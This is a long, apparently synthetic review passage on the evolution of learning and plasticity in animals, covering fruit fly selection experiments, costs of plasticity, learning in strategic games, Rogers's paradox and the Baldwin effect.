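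Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, asked whether learning would also evolve if the same choice was right in every generation. Mery's thesis reports that it did, which seems to contradict the account. This is probably because a constant environment favors a fixed preference only once the animals have the right one. Until then, q is low and learning helps. Eliassen and colleagues note that this advantage may be temporary but could last if the right innate preference is hard to evolve. Stephens's four combinations are therefore best read as predictions about where evolution ends up, since selection can favor learning while a population is still adapting, even if the same conditions later make learning unnecessary.

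### Prepared learning

Experience may be reliable about some things but not others. When an animal has eaten something poisonous, the taste of its last meal is usually a better clue to the cause than a sound it heard at the time. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling found that rats readily learned to avoid a sweet drink if illness followed it, but not if an electric shock did. The rats easily associated lights and sounds with shock, but not with illness. The results suggested that animals inherit a readiness to learn certain associations, which biologists call prepared learning. Many psychologists had previously thought that one general learning process could connect any stimulus with any outcome.

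The argument so far predicts that if r differs between kinds of cue, selection should improve learning about the kinds that have been reliable. Dunlap and Stephens tested this in an experiment published in 2014. They gave fruit flies two places to lay eggs that differed in both odor and color, and varied how reliably each cue indicated where the flies would meet quinine. After 40 generations, Dunlap-Lehtilä reports, flies from environments with reliable odors learned better about odor than about color, and flies from environments with reliable colors did the reverse. Researchers can't experiment on rats' long evolutionary past, but in this study they set the past reliability of each cue themselves.

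It is less clear what evolves in such cases. Heyes, Chater and Dwyer, in *Sinking In*, argue that the Garcia effect has not stood up well to later research, and that animals learn some fears easily because they pay more attention to certain stimuli. In their view, evolution mostly changes what reaches the learning process, not the process itself. A fly that notices odors more will learn more about them, even if it forms associations the same way other flies do. Mery and Kawecki tested their own flies for a related effect by offering them increasingly diluted fruit juice, and both groups responded alike. Under either explanation, past reliability can shape what animals learn easily, so prepared learning alone isn't evidence that the learning rule has evolved.

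### Too many situations to inherit

Dridi and Lehmann (2015) challenge the standard account more directly in *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning*, arguing that learning can evolve even if nothing changes between generations, because an animal may meet more situations than it can inherit responses to. They also object that most earlier models compared learners with animals that could perform only one inherited action. Such a comparison can't separate the benefits of learning from those of plasticity in general, since an animal with inherited responses to different cues would also have beaten the fixed type.

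In one model, the environment contains N situations, each with its own correct response. An animal meets them in blocks of B, much as it might meet one set of foods and predators in a meadow and another by a stream. At each step, a new block replaces the current one with probability s. The animal's memory has m slots. An innate slot permanently holds the correct response to one situation. A learning slot holds a response to a situation the animal met recently and becomes free if that situation doesn't recur soon.

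Let C be the payoff from a correct innate response, L the payoff from a learned one and U the payoff from guessing. In a population whose memory is entirely innate, a mutant with one learning slot does better when

k(N − m + 1)(L − U) > C − U

where k is the probability of meeting the same situation twice in a row, equal to s/N + (1 − s)/B. The right-hand side is the benefit of one innate response, which the mutant gives up. The left-hand side is the expected benefit of being able to learn about every situation for which it has no innate response.

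This example uses some of Dridi and Lehmann's values, a memory of 20 slots and payoffs of 10 for a correct response, 5.5 for a learned one and 1 for a guess. Blocks contain ten situations and change with a probability of 0.1 at each step. With 30 situations in all, the left-hand side is about 4.6 and the right-hand side is 9, so learning can't spread. With 100 situations, the left-hand side is about 33 and learning spreads easily. The threshold is 41 situations, about twice the size of the memory.

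By this result, selection can favor learning without change between generations, but only if there is persistence within a lifetime. If the animal might meet any of the N situations at any moment, k is 1/N, and the left-hand side can never exceed the right, however complex the environment is. Dridi and Lehmann accept this and describe the environment most favorable to learning as complex overall but simple locally.

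How far the argument applies to real animals depends on the memory limit. In the model, each response, innate or learned, takes up one memory slot and helps in only one situation. Real animals generalize, so one inherited rule such as "avoid bitter things" can cover many foods. A few broad rules might therefore be enough in an environment with too many situations for a list of separate responses. The model also predicts that if learning is efficient enough, animals should sometimes have no innate responses. Dridi and Lehmann acknowledge that such animals probably don't exist, and infer that something keeps learning from becoming that efficient. They suggest testing the theory by checking whether species with larger ranges, sharper senses or longer lives learn better. A positive result would be hard to interpret, because the earlier arithmetic also predicts, for a different reason, that long-lived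 animals should learn more.

### Facts that differ from place to place

Inheritance can also fail because the right behavior depends on where an animal lives. A digger wasp has to find its way back to its own burrow, and its genes can't encode the location. A young animal that settles away from its birthplace faces different local conditions from its parents, so it must discover them for itself or copy others. For its lineage, persistence between generations is low even if the landscape doesn't change.

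How long an animal's surroundings stay the same during its life also depends on how much it moves. An animal that stays in one territory can use what it learns there for years, while one that moves on every few days soon has little use for what it learned in the last place.

A drought affects every member of a lineage at once, whereas predation can differ from place to place and so affect members separately. If animals with the wrong fixed preference leave no offspring, a shared change like drought can end their whole lineage, so it gives learning a much greater advantage than local differences do.

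Eliassen and colleagues modeled both kinds of variation in foragers that feed in patches. A patch runs down as the animal eats, so the animal has to decide when to leave. In the model, it leaves when finding another unit of food takes longer than some threshold. One type of forager inherits a threshold that never changes. A learner adjusts its threshold after each patch:

new threshold = (1 − a) × old threshold + a × t

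Here t is the average time it took to find a unit of food in the last patch, including travel, and a is the weight given to recent experience. The researchers simulated 2,000 foragers of each type over a season of 4,000 time steps. They varied how much patches differed, how the average food supply changed and how irregularly foragers found food.

If the habitat's average food supply stayed constant through the season, learning about it had no value, even though patches differed. If food became more plentiful, learners did better than foragers with a fixed threshold. Larger differences between patches reduced this advantage, because learners had to visit more patches to estimate the average. These differences did favor judging each patch by its own yield, as both types of forager did, over leaving every patch after the same time.

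The learners did well under changing conditions, but the model compared them only with foragers that had a single fixed threshold, which is the kind of comparison that Dridi and Lehmann criticize. Within each simulated habitat, food increased in the same way every season, so a forager born with a timetable for lowering its threshold could have done better than the learner without sampling anything.

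Learning in these simulations was most accurate when there was little change and patches were similar, but a fixed threshold also worked well in those conditions, so an animal that could easily learn something may have no reason to. Fixed thresholds also did better when food was declining, because learners did most of their sampling early in the season, when time spent traveling between patches made them miss the most food.

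Some real animals use experience only where it is informative. Eliassen and colleagues cite work on *Cotesia glomerata*, a parasitic wasp that searches for caterpillars of several species. When its hosts are evenly spread, the wasp follows a simple rule and ignores how many it has just found. When they are clustered, finding one suggests others are nearby, and the wasp adjusts its search to its recent encounters.

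## Costs and limits of plasticity

Models of plasticity usually include a fitness cost for the ability to adjust, but modelers have to choose its size. Real organisms are far from fully plastic. *Condition dependence and the paradox of missing plasticity costs* (De Lisle and Rowe, 2023) cites a synthesis of plant transplant experiments in which about half of the traits showed no significant plasticity. A high cost would explain this, but researchers have found few clear cases of one in decades of searching, except perhaps in learning.

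### How a cost differs from a limit

A cost of plasticity is the fitness an organism loses by being able to adjust, compared with a fixed organism that shows the same trait in the same environment. A limit is a failure to produce the best trait.

*Constraints on the evolution of phenotypic plasticity* (Murren, Auld and colleagues, 2015) explains costs with three water-flea genotypes. One always grows a 200-micrometer spine, one always grows an 800-micrometer spine, and a plastic one grows the longer spine only when it detects predators. Suppose that among predators the fixed long-spined genotype leaves 10 offspring and the plastic one leaves 9. Their spines are equally long, so the difference is a cost of plasticity.

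Now suppose the plastic genotype's spine reaches only 700 micrometers, and a fixed genotype with a spine of that length would also leave 9 offspring. The plastic animal loses as much as before, but the loss comes from a limit on its plasticity rather than a cost. Counting only offspring would give the same result in both cases.

The cost of a trait is also easy to mistake for a cost of plasticity. In safe water, the fixed long-spined genotype does worse than the short-spined one because it has built armor it doesn't need. Murren and colleagues call this a cost of phenotype. An experimenter who adds predator chemicals but no predators, and finds that armored animals reproduce less, may have measured only the cost of armor. If plasticity itself has a cost, the plastic genotype should also do worse than the fixed short-spined one in safe water, where neither grows a long spine.

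### Kinds of costs and limits

DeWitt, Sih and Wilson proposed the standard classification in 1998, in *Costs and limits of phenotypic plasticity*. It has five kinds of cost:

- Maintenance costs come from keeping up the senses and other machinery that plasticity requires, even in an environment that never calls for a response.
- Production costs are whatever a plastic organism spends on making a trait beyond what a fixed organism spends on the same trait.
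- Information costs are the time, energy and risk that go into finding out about the environment, as when a fish swims up to a predator to inspect it.
- Developmental costs arise if plastic development is less precise, so that individuals scatter around the best trait value.
- Genetic costs arise if the genes behind plasticity harm other traits, or sit close to harmful genes on a chromosome.

Developmental costs don't fit the definition of a cost well, because it compares plastic and fixed animals that show the same trait. A plastic water flea that develops imprecisely can end up with the wrong spine length, so its loss looks more like a limit. *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XV. Genetic assimilation, the Baldwin effect* models this imprecision as a limit, while *Plasticity via feedback reduces the cost of developmental instability* describes it as one of the most commonly discussed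 costs.

One limit on what plastic development can achieve is that cues may be unreliable or too general. In *Plasticity constrained*, Langerhans and DeWitt (2002) found that freshwater snails, which grow defenses against predators, developed maladaptive forms because their cues were too general.

A response can also come too late. Some plants grow extra roots into nitrate-rich patches of soil, but this may be maladaptive if the nitrate moves through the soil faster than the roots can grow (Schneider 2022, *Characterization, costs, cues and future perspectives of phenotypic plasticity*).

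The last limit is a restricted range of traits, as when a plastic water flea never grows a spine quite as long as a specialist's. The range can also narrow with age. *Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development* notes that switching to a different developmental path may become harder as development progresses.

### How researchers measure a cost

The usual experiment raises the same set of genotypes in two environments. To look for a cost among predators, researchers record each genotype's average fitness there, W, and its average trait there, z. They also calculate its plasticity, P, as the difference between its average traits in the two environments. They then fit the equation

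W = b₀ + b₁z + b₂P

The coefficient b₁ estimates how fitness changes with the trait, and b₂ estimates how fitness changes with plasticity among genotypes that have the same trait value. A negative b₂ indicates a cost of plasticity. For example, if b₂ is −0.002 offspring per micrometer, a genotype that lengthens its spine by 600 micrometers leaves 1.2 fewer offspring than a fixed genotype with an equally long spine.

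Trait value (z) and plasticity (P) often rise and fall together. Suppose every genotype in the sample grows a 200-micrometer spine in water without predators. Each genotype's plasticity is then its spine length among predators minus 200, so the genotypes that grow the longest spines among predators are also the most plastic. If they do poorly, we can't determine from these measurements whether the long spines or the plasticity is the cause.

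Statisticians call this collinearity. When it is strong but not perfect, the regression gives an imprecise estimate. At a correlation of 0.95 between z and P, the standard error of b₂ is about 3.2 times what it would be with no correlation (1/√(1 − 0.95²)). Auld, Agrawal and Relyea reported simulations in 2010 in which strong correlations between a trait and its plasticity led to biased conclusions. Including genotypes that reach the same spine length from different starting points helps, but a natural population may not contain any.

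How researchers score plasticity can also affect the pattern of selection they find. Some use only the absolute size of the change, so a genotype that lengthens its spine scores the same as one that shortens it by the same amount. *Multiple modes of selection can influence the role of phenotypic plasticity* reports a field experiment in which fitness had two peaks when plotted against plasticity. The researchers would have missed these peaks if they had ignored the direction of change.

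### What the searches found

In 2009 Van Buskirk and Steiner pooled 536 estimates of the effect of plasticity on fitness. According to Murren and colleagues, 262 were positive, 262 negative and 12 zero, about what we would expect if plasticity had no effect on fitness. But about 20 percent of the estimates were statistically significant in each direction, far more than we would expect by chance. Murren and colleagues suspect that researchers left some null results unpublished, that small samples produced false positives, and that some studies counted the same effect several times by testing genetically related traits.

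De Lisle and Rowe still relied on this analysis in 2023, and newer experiments have not changed its conclusion much. *Phenotypic Plasticity in Arabidopsis thaliana Is Fitness‐Neutral, and Costs Are Lacking* measured seed output in natural strains of thale cress, a small weed, under control conditions, with competitors and with fertilizer, and found no cost of plasticity in any of these environments. Its measure of plasticity ignored direction, though, so it may have missed some effects. Even in the textbook example, the water flea *Daphnia pulex*, growing the defensive spine had a negligible cost in a study cited by *Spatial and temporal heterogeneity alter the cost of plasticity in Pristionchus pacificus*, although that study used a forgiving statistical method.

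Murren and colleagues conclude that most plasticity probably places little burden on the organism. They cite a study that compared more than 900 genes in water fleas that tolerate either a narrow or a broad range of salt levels. It found no difference in three measures of what it takes to express those genes. Murren and colleagues also expect strong selection to make burdensome traits less burdensome. In an ancestor of brewer's yeast, for example, one gene both digested the sugar galactose and helped control the response to it, so the cell kept the gene partly active even without galactose. The gene later duplicated, and one copy became specialized for control and the other for digestion. The cell now makes large amounts of the digestive protein only when galactose is present.

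Organisms can lose plasticity even when keeping it barely reduces their fitness. One reason is that selection stops maintaining what an organism rarely uses. Mutations that break the response do no harm in an environment where it is never needed, so they accumulate. This decay matters more than the fitness lost by keeping the response whenever the rate of such mutations is higher than that loss. For example, if mutations disable a response in one of every 10,000 offspring, decay matters more when keeping the response reduces fitness by less than 0.01 percent.

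In 2007, Maughan and colleagues tested whether keeping an unused plastic response lowers fitness in the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, which forms tough spores when food runs out. They grew five populations for 6,000 generations in conditions where forming spores brought no advantage. From the mutation rate, they predicted how fast the ability would disappear if keeping it had no effect on fitness. All five populations lost it, but only one lost it faster than mutation could explain, and in that population the loss might have spread alongside a separate beneficial mutation. In yeast, by contrast, many mutations in the networks that sense nutrients and control growth were advantageous in a constant environment. Sensing may use a lot of resources, or the yeast may simply have grown better with different traits.

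*Toward a population genetic framework of developmental evolution* (2010) argues that plasticity is limited in variable environments because genes active in only one environment escape selection in all the others and so accumulate harmful mutations. The more alternative forms a lineage maintains, the less effectively selection can maintain each one. A specialist can then outcompete a plastic rival even if the ability to adjust has no cost. Scheiner and Holt likewise consider limits a more promising general explanation than costs for why plasticity isn't found everywhere.

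De Lisle and Rowe are less ready to dismiss costs, because the standard regression can miss them when individuals differ in condition, meaning the total resources available to them. Suppose each unit of plasticity costs one offspring. A genotype with enough food for 10 offspring has 2 units of plasticity and leaves 8. A better-fed genotype, with food for 14 offspring, has 4 units and leaves 10. Plasticity reduced the number of offspring in both, yet the regression shows a gain of one offspring per unit. In their model, the regression detects a cost only if it exceeds the benefits that good condition brings in other ways.

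This would also explain some of the positive estimates in Van Buskirk and Steiner's analysis, which are odd if plasticity simply has no cost. De Lisle and Rowe's second model, in which condition affects the trait instead of the plasticity, could explain why researchers find costs more often in stressful environments. But researchers need to measure condition separately to show that a cost is hidden rather than absent, and few past studies seem to have done so.

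### The costs of learning in flies

Murren and colleagues make an exception for learning. Trial and error takes time and energy. A bumblebee, for instance, needs practice before it can handle a new kind of flower properly. Learning may also require more nerve tissue, which uses a lot of energy. Strictly speaking, the early mistakes are a limit, since the learner does not yet behave correctly, but the energy and the tissue are costs even after it has learned.

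The best evidence comes from fruit flies that Mery and Kawecki selected for better learning in an egg-laying task with quinine. In 2003 they reported that larvae from the selected lines competed less well than unselected larvae when food was scarce. Larvae don't lay eggs, so this disadvantage appeared before the flies had used their learning ability in the task for which it evolved.

Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, then tested whether using the ability has an extra cost. After 57 generations, they took five of the learning lines and five control lines and put 50 males and 50 females in each cage. Every day the flies had three hours of the same quinine training and three hours with quinine-free jellies. They spent the other 18 hours on plain agar with a little yeast, which probably left them short of food. The fruit paired with quinine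 switched daily for 24 days, so the flies had to keep revising what they had learned. Other flies from the same lines followed the same routine without quinine.

From about day 12, the learning lines laid fewer and fewer eggs compared with relatives that were never exposed to quinine. Quinine made no difference to egg laying in the control lines, which showed no detectable learning in this test. Stress from the quinine is therefore unlikely to explain the learning lines' lower egg production, especially since both kinds of fly avoided the bitter jelly almost completely and survived equally well. Among the learning lines, those that learned better also tended to lay fewer eggs.

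The flies' learning got worse after day 12, although flies of the same age kept on ordinary food did not decline. Mery and Kawecki suggest that the training used up energy, or that conflicting memories accumulated and made it harder to decide where to lay eggs. If conflicting memories were the cause, the decline would depend partly on how often the better place to lay changes, and it might be slight in a steadier environment.

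How a memory is stored can also affect an animal's survival. Fruit flies have a stable form of long-term memory, which requires new proteins, and a less stable form that survives anesthesia and needs no new proteins. In *A cost of long-term memory in Drosophila* (2005), Mery and Kawecki trained flies to form one or the other and then deprived them of water. Flies that had formed long-term memories died sooner than untrained flies, while forming the other kind had no detectable effect. A fly with both forms can limit this harm by reserving long-term memory for experiences that are likely to stay relevant.

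Burger and colleagues found in 2008 that fly populations selected for better learning lived 15 percent shorter lives on average than control populations. In the reverse test, young flies from populations selected for long life scored almost 40 percent lower on a learning test. Kolss and Kawecki (2008), in *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress*, also found that flies that had adapted to a poor diet had become worse learners. Such reverse tests make it less likely that the populations selected for learning just happened to carry genes for both good learning and poor health.

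However, Kawecki co-authored all these fly studies, and work on another insect found much smaller trade-offs. *What are the costs of learning?* compared parasitic wasps selected for fast learning with unselected wasps, and found that their brains were the same size. The researchers also measured lifespan, fat reserves, body size and egg production in untrained wasps, and found only modest trade-offs. Perhaps only some ways of improving learning involve large trade-offs. Or the wasps may have had enough food to avoid trade-offs that would have appeared under stress, since Mery and Kawecki kept their flies hungry to make trade-offs easier to detect.

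### Whether selection has already removed the costs

A common explanation for the missing costs is that natural selection has already removed genotypes with high-cost forms of plasticity, so biologists who sample wild populations find only the low-cost forms. De Lisle and Rowe think that a related bias, in which plasticity evolves only in traits where its costs were already low, may contribute a great deal to the results.

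The reply that selection has already eliminated costly gene combinations could explain any failure to find a cost, so it needs a test that could count against it. One such test is to cross plants from different populations, which reshuffles their genes and can restore the eliminated combinations. Maherali, Caruso and colleagues (2010) did this with slender wild oats in *Adaptive Value and Costs of Physiological Plasticity to Soil Moisture Limitation*. De Lisle and Rowe report that lines from such crosses reveal costs more readily than natural families, but suggest that this is because crossing breaks the link between plasticity and condition. Scheiner and Holt also list the wild oat study among those showing that costs are rare. The crosses therefore give the reply only weak support.

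The evidence from flies supports it better. The better learners evolved so quickly from wild Basel flies that the wild population must already have had the genetic variation for better learning. Selection had not already produced better learners in the wild, either because better learning brought little benefit or because it did more harm than good. The losses in the selected lines make the second explanation plausible. A survey of the original flies could easily have missed this harm, because few of them would have had the harmful combinations of genes.

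If selection removed the costs of plasticity only by eliminating costly genotypes, as may have happened in the flies, a lineage that evolves greater plasticity will face those costs again. But the old cost no longer constrains a lineage that has evolved a less costly mechanism, as in yeast.

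## When the environment consists of other learners

When animals interact, the payoff from an action depends on what the others do, and they may be learning too. A drought, by contrast, is just as severe however many animals have learned to cope with it. A bird that lives by taking food from others does well in a flock of searchers and badly in a flock of thieves. Biologists call this frequency dependence, meaning that how well a strategy does depends on how common it and its rivals are.

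In *The Stability of Strategic Plasticity*, Smead and Zollman (2009) used mathematical analysis to conclude that when nothing varies except what other players do, selection tends to reduce or eliminate learning, even where it favored learning at first. They mostly rejected the idea that frequency dependence favors learning because every new partner is in a sense a new environment.

### Why fixed types can invade

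An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone uses it. A rare mutant can invade if its average payoff is higher than the residents' when almost every partner is a resident.

Smead and Zollman apply this test to a population of learners. Their argument has four premises:

1. Players meet in random pairs and play the same game many times. The payoffs never change, so the only thing to learn about is the partner.
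2. A learner finds the best response to a fixed partner. Two learners settle into a Nash equilibrium, a pair of actions from which neither would gain by changing alone.
3. Learning lowers a learner's payoff by a small amount, c, whoever the partner is.
4. A fixed mutant can play the action that the learners have settled on. Nearly all its partners are learners, and they respond to it as they would to each other.

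The mutant gets the same payoff as a learner but doesn't lose c, so it can invade. If the equilibrium gives one player a higher payoff, the mutant can take that player's side and do even better. Smead and Zollman prove that learners are open to invasion in every symmetric game with two players and two actions. The exceptions are larger games in which the best equilibrium for both players involves acting at random, as in rock-paper-scissors. A learner beats anyone who always plays rock, so only an unpredictable mutant can invade.

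In an example coordination game, two players each earn 3 if both play A, 1 if both play B, and 0 if they differ. Learning lowers a player's payoff by 0.1, and two learners who play each other settle on A.

| | Against A | Against B | Against a learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Learner | 2.9 | 0.9 | 2.9 |

If half the population always plays A and half always plays B, the A players average 1.5, the B players 0.5 and a rare learner 1.9, so learners spread. Once nearly everyone is a learner, learners average 2.9, but a fixed A player earns 3 and invades. Learners can't return after that because they still earn only 2.9 among A players.

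A learner does 0.9 better than an A player against B players and 0.1 worse against everyone else, so it is ahead only while B players make up more than 10 percent of the population. But B players do badly once learners and A players are common, and their share falls below 10 percent. Learning therefore helps remove the variation that made it useful. Smead and Zollman often found this rise and fall of learners in their calculations, and they liken it to one part of the Baldwin effect, the influence of learning on genetic evolution.

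Learning can survive in Hawk-Dove, a model of contests over a resource, even though it leaves everyone worse off. Two Hawks earn 0 each, two Doves earn 2 each, and when a Hawk meets a Dove the Hawk earns 3 and the Dove 1. Without learners, the population settles at half Hawks and half Doves, with an average payoff of 1.5. A learner plays Dove against Hawks and Hawk against Doves. In this population it averages 1.9 after subtracting c = 0.1, so learners spread and the Doves disappear. Hawks remain because every learner yields to them. The population settles at 55 percent Hawks and 45 percent learners, and the average payoff falls to 1.35.

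### How a fixed player can influence learners

In small groups, a fixed player can gain more than it saves by not learning, because it changes what the learners around it do. *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* (McNamara, Dall and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five players who repeatedly choose between two actions. Each scores a point for every other player who chose the opposite action. If they all choose at random, they average 2 points. If one player always chooses the second action and the other four learn, the learners adjust until both actions earn them the same average score, which happens when they choose the second action a third of the time. They still average 2, while the fixed player averages about 2.67. By the same arithmetic, the fixed player scores a third more than the learners in a group of five, an eighth more in a group of ten and about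 1 percent more in a group of 100.

Even if learning carries no fitness penalty, selection may not favor better learners. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, modeled players who varied in how strongly they responded to payoff differences, and let this sensitivity evolve. In most prisoner's dilemmas, where defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, sensitivity rose without limit. Average payoffs fell because players became better at learning that defecting gives them the higher payoff.

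In many snowdrift games, sensitivity stopped rising. These games resemble Hawk-Dove and are usually described as two drivers who each want the other to clear the road. In one of Couto and colleagues' examples, a driver earns 0.1 by clearing the road alone and 0 if neither driver clears it. A less sensitive player often refuses even when clearing the road would earn it more. Its more sensitive partner then learns to clear the road, so the less sensitive player earns 1.5.

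### What keeps learners in a population

Smead and Zollman's argument assumes that the payoffs stay the same. If outside events change them, B may become the better choice for a player fixed on A, and the earlier comparison between learning and inherited preferences applies again. Robalino and Robson (2014), in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, reach a similar conclusion about learning other players' preferences. When new situations keep arising, a player who has learned an opponent's preferences can use them to predict what the opponent will do next, and this advantage outweighs the disadvantage of having to learn if that disadvantage is small enough.

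Repeated disturbance can also help learners. In the coordination game above, learners would stay ahead if migrants kept the share of B players above 10 percent. Differences between players also matter because the best action may depend on a player's own abilities, and an inherited action may not suit those abilities.

Learners might also be stable if their mistakes harmed fixed types more than other learners. Smead and Zollman tested a version of this idea in which the only disadvantage of learning was exploratory mistakes, which affect both partners. Learners resisted invasion in only a narrow class of coordination games among the symmetric two-action games. In one such game, learners who err 10 percent of the time get an average payoff of about 1.81 with each other, while a fixed player gets 1.80 with them. The difference comes from the occasions when two learners err at the same time and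 happen to coordinate.

### Producers and scroungers

The producer-scrounger game describes a flock in which each bird either searches for food or joins others that have found some. Scrounging yields the most food when few birds do it. According to an earlier theoretical analysis, learning by some birds keeps learning from evolving in the rest. If the learners keep switching roles until both yield the same amount of food, a bird with a fixed role does just as well without learning.

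In *Evolution of learned strategy choice in a frequency-dependent game*, Katsnelson, Motro and colleagues simulated the learning itself and got a different result. Learning spread through the whole population when the environment fluctuated enough and the players differed from each other. Without enough fluctuation or difference, an innate choice of role was likely to take over. The two results are compatible, because the earlier argument works best for interchangeable birds in a flock that has reached equilibrium. Fluctuation keeps moving the equilibrium, and if birds differ, both roles can be equally successful on average while a skilled searcher still does better by searching.

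Birds seem to learn which role works better for them. Morand-Ferron and Giraldeau (2010), in *Learning behaviorally stable solutions to producer–scrounger games*, trained birds under conditions that led to more or less scrounging, then tested them all under the same conditions. Birds whose training had led to more scrounging still scrounged more, which a fixed rule alone can't explain. In the wild, Aplin and Morand-Ferron (2017), in *Stable producer–scrounger dynamics in wild birds*, followed five subpopulations at a feeding task that the birds learned from each other. Distinct producers and scroungers emerged within four weeks, individuals kept their roles over three years, and slower learners were more likely to scrounge. Neither study measured whether learners left more offspring than birds with an innate role would have.

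The roles may in turn affect how learning evolves. In the simulations of *Co-evolution of learning complexity and social foraging strategies*, producers evolved complex learning rules and scroungers evolved simple ones, because complex rules help only after many learning steps and scroungers seldom got enough. McNamara and colleagues let inherited biases in learning evolve in a producer-scrounger game. After 50,000 generations of asexual reproduction, one type overvalued food it had scrounged, another overvalued food it had found, and a third was fairly unbiased and could settle into either role. All three types still learned, but their inherited biases inclined the first toward scrounging and the second toward producing.

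### Rogers's paradox

Animals can scrounge information as well as food. Copying another animal's behavior (social learning) usually takes less effort and is safer than learning alone (individual learning). *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers, 1988) used an imaginary species called the snerdwump to show that natural selection can produce the capacity for culture without culture raising average fitness, contrary to what many social scientists had assumed.

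Snerdwumps live in an environment with two states, each of which calls for a different behavior. Suppose the right behavior gives a fitness of 2 and the wrong one 0. Individual learners always find the right behavior, but learning reduces their fitness by c, so it is 2 − c whatever the others do. Copiers adopt the behavior of a random member of the previous generation without losing any fitness. In each generation, something disturbs the environment with probability u, after which both states are equally likely.

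Copied behavior must originally have come from an individual learner. If copiers make up a share p of the population, the probability that it came from one t generations ago is p^(t − 1) × (1 − p). The probability of no disturbance since then is (1 − u)^t. After a disturbance, the behavior is no better than a guess, which earns 1 on average. Adding up over all values of t gives

copier's fitness = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u))

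This falls as copiers become more common, because their information gets older. Setting it equal to 2 − c gives the equilibrium share of copiers:

p = (c − u) / (c(1 − u))

Suppose c = 0.5 and u = 0.2. Individual learners have a fitness of 1.5 and the first copiers have 1.8, so copying spreads. Once copiers make up 75 percent of the population, both types have a fitness of 1.5 and copying stops spreading. Rogers's paradox is that copying takes little effort and most of the population does it, yet nobody is fitter than when everyone learned alone.

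### Replies to the paradox

In *Evolution of learning strategies in temporally and spatially variable environments*, Aoki and Feldman (2014) point out that the result follows directly from two premises. Both types must have equal fitness if they persist together, and the fitness of individual learners is constant. A model can therefore avoid the paradox if copiers replace individual learners altogether or if culture makes individual learning more effective. Of the eight models for which their summary table gives an answer, the paradox always occurs in two, disappears under some conditions in four, and never occurs in two.

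Copiers can take over if information goes out of date gradually. In one model, selection removes many carriers of outdated behavior before the next generation can copy them. If 5 percent of correct information becomes outdated each generation and individual learning kills 20 percent of those who attempt it, a population of copiers has an average fitness of 0.95, compared with 0.8 for individual learners. In another model, an environmental change makes all existing behavior wrong at once. Copiers can't survive alone in that model, and the paradox applies again.

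Most other replies let individuals combine the two kinds of learning. In 2007 Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda proposed the critical social learner, which copies first and learns for itself only if the copied behavior is wrong. In the snerdwump example, copied behavior would be right 90 percent of the time in a population of critical learners. They would lose 0.5 in fitness to individual learning only in the other 10 percent of cases, so their average fitness would be 1.95 instead of 1.5. This assumes that an animal can tell with little effort or risk whether a behavior works, which is plausible for cracking a nut but less so for avoiding a rare predator.

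Individuals can also divide up what they learn. *Resolving Rogers' Paradox with Specialized Hybrid Learners* reports that copying raised average fitness in a more complex environment where individuals could specialize and combine copying with learning on their own. A more realistic model does not necessarily produce this gain. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* added age groups to Rogers's model, and pure copying still did not raise average fitness.

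Researchers have also applied the model to people who learn from AI systems that have learned from people. In the simulations of *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025), adding several such systems left the population about as well adapted as one of only individual learners. Matching each learner to a suitable source raised the population's collective understanding. This matching is another form of selective copying, but it requires someone to know which source suits which learner.

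Selection can favor a type of learning that leaves the population worse off. *The form of uncertainty affects selection for social learning* compared evolving populations with populations made up of a single type. When individuals lived long and had only two behaviors to choose from, populations sometimes evolved to learn without copying, although a population that also copied would have earned more.

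## The Baldwin effect and genetic assimilation

Learning can affect which genes spread without changing the genes that an animal passes on, because it affects which animals survive and how many offspring they leave. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, but they have used the name for three different claims, which need separate evidence. The first is that learning keeps a population alive in a new environment long enough to adapt genetically. The second is that learning changes which genes selection favors, or how strongly it favors them. The third is that behavior every generation once had to learn becomes innate.

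### Baldwin's proposal and Simpson's doubts

In the 1890s biologists were arguing about whether offspring can inherit traits their parents acquired during life. Radick recounts in *The Baldwin Effect and the Potentialities for Thoughtful Darwinism around 1900* how the psychologists James Mark Baldwin and Conwy Lloyd Morgan and the paleontologist Henry Fairfield Osborn independently proposed a way around the dispute in 1896. They thought natural selection alone could turn an acquired trait into a hereditary one.

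Baldwin's *A New Factor in Evolution* gives the example of animals that hold objects with the thumb and fingers on the same side. Under pressure, some of them learn to grip with the thumb opposite the fingers. If this grip is so useful that all the young that fail to learn it die, the next generation consists of animals able to learn it. The species can then survive indefinitely by learning the grip, until inherited variations make it an instinct. The example illustrates all three claims: learning keeps the animals alive, selection removes those that can't learn, and the grip eventually becomes innate.

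The last step is hard to explain, because an animal born with the grip has no obvious advantage if every other animal learns it. Baldwin accepted that learning shields animals from selection, but replied that an instinct is still useful in ways that imitation is not. His argument works only if learning is slower, riskier or less reliable than instinct, or uses up something the animal needs. Learning does seem to use up such resources sometimes, since the fruit flies that had to keep learning laid fewer eggs.

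The paleontologist George Gaylord Simpson named the Baldwin effect in 1953 and divided it into three steps. First, individuals acquire a useful modification that isn't hereditary. Second, genetic variants that produce a similar trait occur in the population. Third, selection spreads those variants. Learning doesn't cause the variants to appear, so each step is ordinary biology. Simpson concluded that the effect is possible and may have happened, but has no major implications for evolutionary theory. *Beyond the Baldwin Effect* describes his conclusion as probably right.

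Evidence from nature is thin. *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari, 2014) discusses dark-eyed juncos, songbirds that colonized coastal California. Yeh and Price had suggested that a plastic change in the breeding season helped the birds establish themselves there. That would support the claim that plasticity helps populations survive, but nobody had shown that the new breeding season had become genetic. Santos and colleagues knew of no clear natural case in which a plastic change first aided survival and then became genetic.

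### Waddington's heat-shocked flies

Genetic assimilation occurs when a trait that needs an environmental trigger evolves to appear without it. Waddington (1953), in *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character*, produced it in the laboratory with a trait unrelated to learning. He heated fruit fly pupae from a wild Edinburgh strain to 40°C for four hours. About a third of the adults had a gap in a small wing vein, the posterior crossvein, or lacked the vein. No flies of this strain had the defect when they developed at normal temperatures.

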